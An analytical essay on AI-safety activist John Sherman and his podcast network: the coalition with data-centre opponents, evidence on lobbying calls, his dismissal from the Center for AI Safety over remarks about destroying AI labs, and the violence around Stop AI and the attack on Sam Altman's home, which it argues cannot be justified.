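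Sparber knows how companies beat regulators, so his warning deserves attention. But liability also depends on law, because a court has to hold the company responsible and legislators can change the rules it applies. A company can fear a lawsuit over a chatbot that harms a child, but liability works badly against extinction because nobody would be left to sue. The strategy could still make companies more careful in general, or leave them less money to build larger systems. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global, who was on the show two weeks after Sparber, also doubted that regulation alone would be enough, but he wanted to build a mass movement and argued that even small protests matter.

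### The alliance with data-centre opponents

Opposition to data centres drew crowds for Sherman that warnings about extinction had not. PauseAI said around 500 people joined its London march, which it called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. According to the AI Risk Network, more than 500 people protested against a single proposed data centre near San Angelo, Texas, in April 2026.

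Sherman began interviewing the people behind such protests. In May he spoke to Elena Schlossberg, who founded the Coalition to Protect Prince William County in Virginia after Amazon proposed a data-centre campus there in 2014. Her group fought Amazon and the power company Dominion Energy for four years. It showed that 97 percent of the power from a planned transmission line would go to Amazon, and proposed a policy to make Amazon pay for the line. The group lost the first round but eventually won. Schlossberg told Sherman that the way to slow AI was to stop subsidising its electricity, because companies that pay their own bills build less wastefully.

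Two Texans followed in late August and early September. One was Gary, a retired emergency manager who had co-founded the group Protect Round Rock and investigated a fire at a data centre near his home. The fire took 44 firefighters almost five hours to control. He had testified to Texas legislative committees four times in two months. He thought fire was a good argument because developers had prepared answers about noise and water but not yet about fire. He suggested that listeners ask their fire marshal whether the local code covers battery storage, whether the building has passed the relevant fire test, how many crews there are, and what training they have had.

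The other Texan was David Senter, president of the American Agriculture Movement, who was worried about dry wells and rural fire departments. He said his organisation had voted unanimously in January to oppose data centres on farmland. Like Gary, he stressed that the issue united people who agreed on little else.

Sherman concluded, as he had already told Jeffrey Ladish in June, that ordinary people have more power than they think. He argued that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops one of the world's largest companies, it becomes harder to believe that the public is helpless. The ballot results of 3 November 2026 support that point. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. Voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota.

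But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found opponents talking about utility bills, water use and air pollution, not extinction. Sherman joined a movement that was already winning and did not create the public mood behind it. In a poll by Heatmap News and Embold Research, the share of voters opposed to a data centre near their home rose from about 43 percent in August 2025 to 75 percent a year later. PBS's *Why communities are revolting against data centers* cites another poll in which seven in ten Americans were opposed and a majority would support a national moratorium.

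It is also unclear how much these victories slow down AI. Schlossberg won her fight, but Prince William County now has roughly 130 data centres and another 130 planned. An earlier guest, Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment, said the whole industry was waiting for power equipment from about five manufacturers, according to the AI Risk Network. If equipment is what limits construction, a town that rejects a data centre may only free up transformers for one in another town, though Billow did not draw this conclusion himself. A national moratorium would be different, because builders could not move to another town.

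The alliance could still help by bringing Sherman a new audience. He asked Schlossberg how people would react if he came to one of her meetings and talked about extinction for ten minutes. She replied that she had seen people's eyes open once somebody laid out the full picture. But she was talking about suppliers and technologists who had expected to profit from AI, and residents worried about their water might react differently. Gary thought the anti-data-centre coalition might be the most persuadable audience for the subject, though nobody has tested this.

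### Do calls and protests move lawmakers?

Groups that ask people to call Congress usually base their case on electoral incentives. De Simone argues that members want to be re-elected, need to know what voters care about, and hear from few of them. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a call changes a vote. A politician who hears from supporters of a bill and then votes for it may have planned to anyway.

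Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan and randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. That is a large effect for something so easy to do, and good evidence that calls can work. But it may not carry over to AI. The Michigan legislators faced a definite vote on a bill that no trillion-dollar industry opposed, while Americans who call Congress about a global treaty are asking for something no member can deliver alone.

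Campaigners prefer to cite a victory from 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation from a budget bill. A House committee had added the ban. Before the Senate vote, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to spend five minutes calling and emailing their senators. Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI* attributes the result to Americans who "spoke up".

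They may have helped, but the vote was so lopsided that it is hard to credit to callers. Senators who had heard from nobody must have voted the same way as those who had heard from hundreds. The appeal itself pointed out that the ban also seemed to break a Senate rule against putting non-budget matters in a budget bill. States had their own reasons to defend their laws, and blocking a proposal is much easier than passing one. The victory did not last. By the time of Action Network's appeal, President Trump was pressing Congress to put a similar ban into a defence bill.

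The support of the hundred or so British parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's campaign is better evidence in one respect, because its staff briefed particular politicians and then asked them for a particular thing. Those who agreed to a briefing may have been sympathetic already, but many probably would not have issued a statement about superintelligence without being asked. PauseAI's British branch had a similar success in August 2025, when more than 60 politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. However, politicians risk much less by signing something than by voting, and ControlAI's results came from full-time staff, so they are weak evidence of what a parent with a phone script could achieve.

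In December 2025, Sherman interviewed Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who takes extinction risk seriously. Foster said the structure of Congress prevents it from responding fast enough. He was interested in ways to verify who is using large amounts of computing power. If he is right about Congress, many calls could convince members that AI is urgent and still leave them unable to act in time. Foster's own concern is poor evidence that calls work, since his background gave him better reason than most to notice the problem unprompted.

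Protests are harder still to assess, because they usually come with other kinds of pressure. *PauseCon US* announced a programme for April 2026 with a day of training, meetings in congressional offices and a demonstration outside the Capitol. If an office later changed its position, it would be hard to tell which part was responsible. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes coming away impressed by the training and by volunteers who kept following up with their representatives, and more supportive of PauseAI's approach. Events like this can turn sympathisers into more committed activists, which Sherman thinks the movement badly needs.

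Nobody appears to have studied what the show's listeners did after hearing it. Sherman could easily find out part of the answer by giving his audience a dedicated link to the PauseAI US phone tool. The two organisations could then count how many people followed the link and how many went on to leave a voicemail.

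## The dismissal from the Center for AI Safety and the dispute over angry language

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman in May 2025 as its director of public engagement and national spokesperson, available for interviews on television, radio and podcasts. CAIS also promised emotional video advertisements, work with influencers and grassroots partnerships to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation".

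In the announcement, Sherman said extinction meant "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said he was thrilled with the appointment and that the public deserved a say about superintelligence. CAIS was therefore willing to publish vivid language about extinction under its own name. It later objected to Sherman's narrower comments about how the public was likely to respond to AI companies.

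After CAIS hired Sherman, clips from older episodes of *For Humanity* spread online, and CAIS dismissed him. Liron Shapira, who presents *Warning Shots* with Sherman, drew attention to the dismissal on X, where CAIS had also posted about it. The exact date is uncertain, but Sherman probably held the job for weeks rather than months, because people arguing about the dismissal called him a recent hire and his notes to a June 2025 episode mention non-violence and a newly funded nonprofit.

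### "Would" or "should"

Accounts of the offending remarks differ on whether Sherman said people *would* or *should* destroy AI laboratories. Someone who objected to the dismissal described him as saying that people would try to destroy the laboratories if they understood how great the danger was. A critic described him as saying that people should burn down the laboratories and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder. Both were paraphrasing, and neither gave the context of the remarks, so Sherman's exact words remain uncertain.

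The first version is a prediction. It may be wrong, but a police chief could make it too, and a company could use it to decide how many guards to hire. The second version recommends setting fire to buildings where people work.

A prediction can still imply approval. If a speaker says that anyone who really understood the danger would burn the place down, some listeners may take that as a test of whether they understand it. Only tone and context can show whether he meant it that way, and a compilation of clips removes the context. One of Sherman's defenders believed he had been working through thought experiments on a show where he talks for hours. The defender compared him to someone who says a small nuclear accident would be better than a large one, and whose opponents then edit the recording so that he seems to want the small one.

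The part about jail is less alarming than the part about fire, because jailing someone requires a law, a prosecutor and a trial. The idea had also come up on the show before. According to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the podcast promoted an October 2024 episode with a quotation from its guest Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people.

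Neither version would likely be a crime in the United States. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A podcast remark about what people would or should do, at no particular time, falls well short of that standard. But CAIS was choosing someone to speak for it, and an employer can reasonably hold that person to a higher standard than the law does.

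### Where the $160,000 fits

CAIS is the largest known donor to Sherman's network, which makes the break harder to interpret. The AI Risk Network listed $160,000 from CAIS among the money it had received, without a date or a purpose. CAIS may have paid it before the dismissal, as part of the support it had promised for his new podcasts, or afterwards, so that the project could continue separately. In June, Sherman referred to a newly funded nonprofit, which is consistent with either possibility.

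Some ties between Sherman and CAIS remained. In show notes from September 2025, The AI Risk Network still sent listeners to a petition on CAIS's website and invited them to "follow the movement" through CAIS's X account. If the money did come after the dismissal, CAIS was presumably content for Sherman to keep making podcasts as long as he didn't speak in its name.

### Was CAIS right to dismiss him?

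Sherman's defenders were angrier with CAIS than with the people who had spread the clips. The objector who described his remark as a prediction thought it was defensible and that CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign. In this objector's view, giving in was wrong in principle and was also bad publicity because it made the campaigners look right.

Others asked why CAIS had hired him, when anyone could have listened to the dozens of episodes he had published. One reader thought CAIS's post on X could only mean either that it was bowing to pressure or that it considered such statements grounds for dismissal but hadn't realised Sherman made them. The reader thought both reflected badly on CAIS. That is fair, but an organisation that has failed to check a new employee's record still has to decide what to do once it knows, and keeping him would not have corrected that mistake.

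CAIS also had a practical reason to dismiss Sherman. It wants AI legislation, so its staff need to work with politicians, who could be embarrassed if their allies employed someone associated with burning down laboratories. An opponent could use a single clip of his remarks against a bill. A more sympathetic commenter suggested that people should say what Sherman said, but perhaps from a different organisation, which is roughly what happened.

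The best reply is that giving way encourages opponents to look for the next clip. That is a real drawback, and it would matter a lot if CAIS had dismissed a researcher over an old joke. It matters less here because Sherman's job was to speak in public, and his earlier public statements were the main evidence of how he would do it.

CAIS kept trying to reach the public after dismissing Sherman. On 8 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, a communications strategist who had worked at Robinhood and Meta, as its head of public engagement. Her job is to turn safety research into stories that move people outside the technical community. CAIS had wanted something similar from Sherman, though he came from a campaigning podcast rather than from corporate public affairs, as she does.

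### Unstable listeners

The critic who accused Sherman of recommending arson also argued that anyone with a large audience speaks to every listener, including some who are unwell or already inclined to violence. The critic pointed to as many as six deaths linked to the Zizians, a fringe group that grew out of the Bay Area circles where people worry about AI. A defender of Sherman answered that he had not called for violence and was not morally responsible for what others did. The critic replied that a statement can be legal and still be reckless.

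The critic is right that speakers are responsible for more than the law of incitement covers. But if nobody could describe a terrible danger in case a disturbed person heard, doctors could not warn about epidemics. A sensible limit is to ask how much of the point a speaker would lose by wording it differently. Sherman would lose nothing by leaving out the mention of fire and saying only that the public would be furious if it understood the risk.

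On 21 November 2025, a few days after the critic's warning, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of Kirchner. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. On the morning of the lockdown, Stop AI members found his home unlocked and empty. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. He was still missing in April 2026.

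Kirchner had been Sherman's guest 13 months earlier, in an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI". Kirchner said activists did not care about their criminal records, because a record would not matter if everyone would soon be dead. The show promoted the episode with another quote from him, "I'm willing to DIE for this."

After Sam disappeared, Sherman appealed to him publicly. "Sam, do not do anything violent," he wrote, adding that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". Sherman also deleted the episode from YouTube and the podcast apps. His documentary about Stop AI, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, also disappeared from them after about 60,000 views.

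Kirchner had already co-founded Stop AI and blocked OpenAI's entrance when Sherman interviewed him, so he is poor evidence that listening to *For Humanity* makes people dangerous. But Sherman did give him a sympathetic platform and advertised the most extreme part of his reasoning. If a criminal record doesn't matter because everyone will soon be dead, it is hard to say which crimes the argument rules out. Taking the episodes down was a prudent way to stop promoting him, but listeners can no longer easily check how Sherman responded to him. Weiss-Blatt says she kept copies of both episodes.

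### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The fire injured no one. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who is also accused of going to OpenAI's headquarters, trying to break its glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that the suspect had joined the group's public chat server on Discord about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages. According to Fortune (2026), PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". Stop AI said that he had also joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups said he had never been a member.

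No evidence connects the suspect with Sherman or his podcast. His name came up because Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, asked Weiss-Blatt about the wider movement, and she pointed to the film *Near Midnight in Suicide City*. In it, Sherman interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who urges activists to grasp how soon extinction might come. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even when nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

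RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, blamed the violence on "AI doomers" convinced that advanced computers will destroy humanity, and Altman called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Altman had used similar rhetoric himself in a 2015 blog post, quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that after the attack, commentators variously blamed Stop AI, the news media and Altman.

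This makes it awkward for an AI company to blame campaigners for repeating what its own industry has said. But it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt, because if apocalyptic talk pushes a few people towards violence, it may do so whoever is speaking. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) applied the argument to the industry as well. Its opening example is the trailer for Daniel Roher's documentary, in which technology figures take turns predicting disaster.

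One response from people worried about extinction was *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post that calls it a double standard to blame those who raise awareness of a risk for what others do about it. The post also addresses the taunt that anyone who truly believed in the danger would be bombing AI companies, which critics use to suggest that campaigners are insincere. The taunt rests on the same premise as the attacks, that believing in the risk commits a person to violence.

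The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, pointed out that threats and attacks on American public figures had risen against Republicans and Democrats alike, so AI alone cannot explain the increase. The most frightening reaction to the attack he had seen came from an Instagram comment section unconnected to any AI safety group. Both points weaken the claim that extinction talk is the main cause, though such talk could still affect which target an angry person picks.

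Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it was wrong to blame violence on the existence of campaign groups. He thought that ignoring them could make matters worse, citing the Luddites, who he said turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do". If she is right, a show that frightens people is safer when it also gives them a meeting to attend or an office to call, though nobody has measured whether such groups calm more people than they inflame.

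### Why high stakes do not justify violence

The hardest version of the problem is that if AI is likely to kill eight billion people, an attack that made this even slightly less likely might seem to save more lives than it took. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder, came close to this argument in September 2024, when he wrote that if people treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger they were creating, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence.

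Sherman's plea to Kirchner contains the practical argument against violence. Several companies in more than one country are building these systems, so an attack on one executive or office would not stop the work. It would win sympathy for the victims and give governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. It would also help destroy the broad public support that a treaty or law needs.

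That answer is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't rule out violence for somebody who thinks he has found an attack that would work. The moral answer allows fewer exceptions. PauseAI wrote that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". A person's P(doom) is also a private guess, and if a high enough guess gave someone the right to kill, anybody could acquire that right by becoming frightened enough.

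None of this rules out force by a government acting under law. In the *Time* article that first alarmed Sherman, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on states to impose limits on AI, by force if necessary. *You can't trust violence* defends that as a legitimate use of state power. People can reasonably think his proposal dangerous, but a government enforcing a treaty is accountable for its actions in a way that a man with a bottle of kerosene is not.

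Sherman has clearly opposed violence, but his language about the people who build AI is more of a problem. "Team Kill Us" and his talk of developers toying with children's lives go beyond warning that a technology could kill everyone, because they cast people as culprits. An angry listener can do very little to a technology but could find its developers at home. Sherman could drop the accusations and keep every factual claim he makes about extinction.
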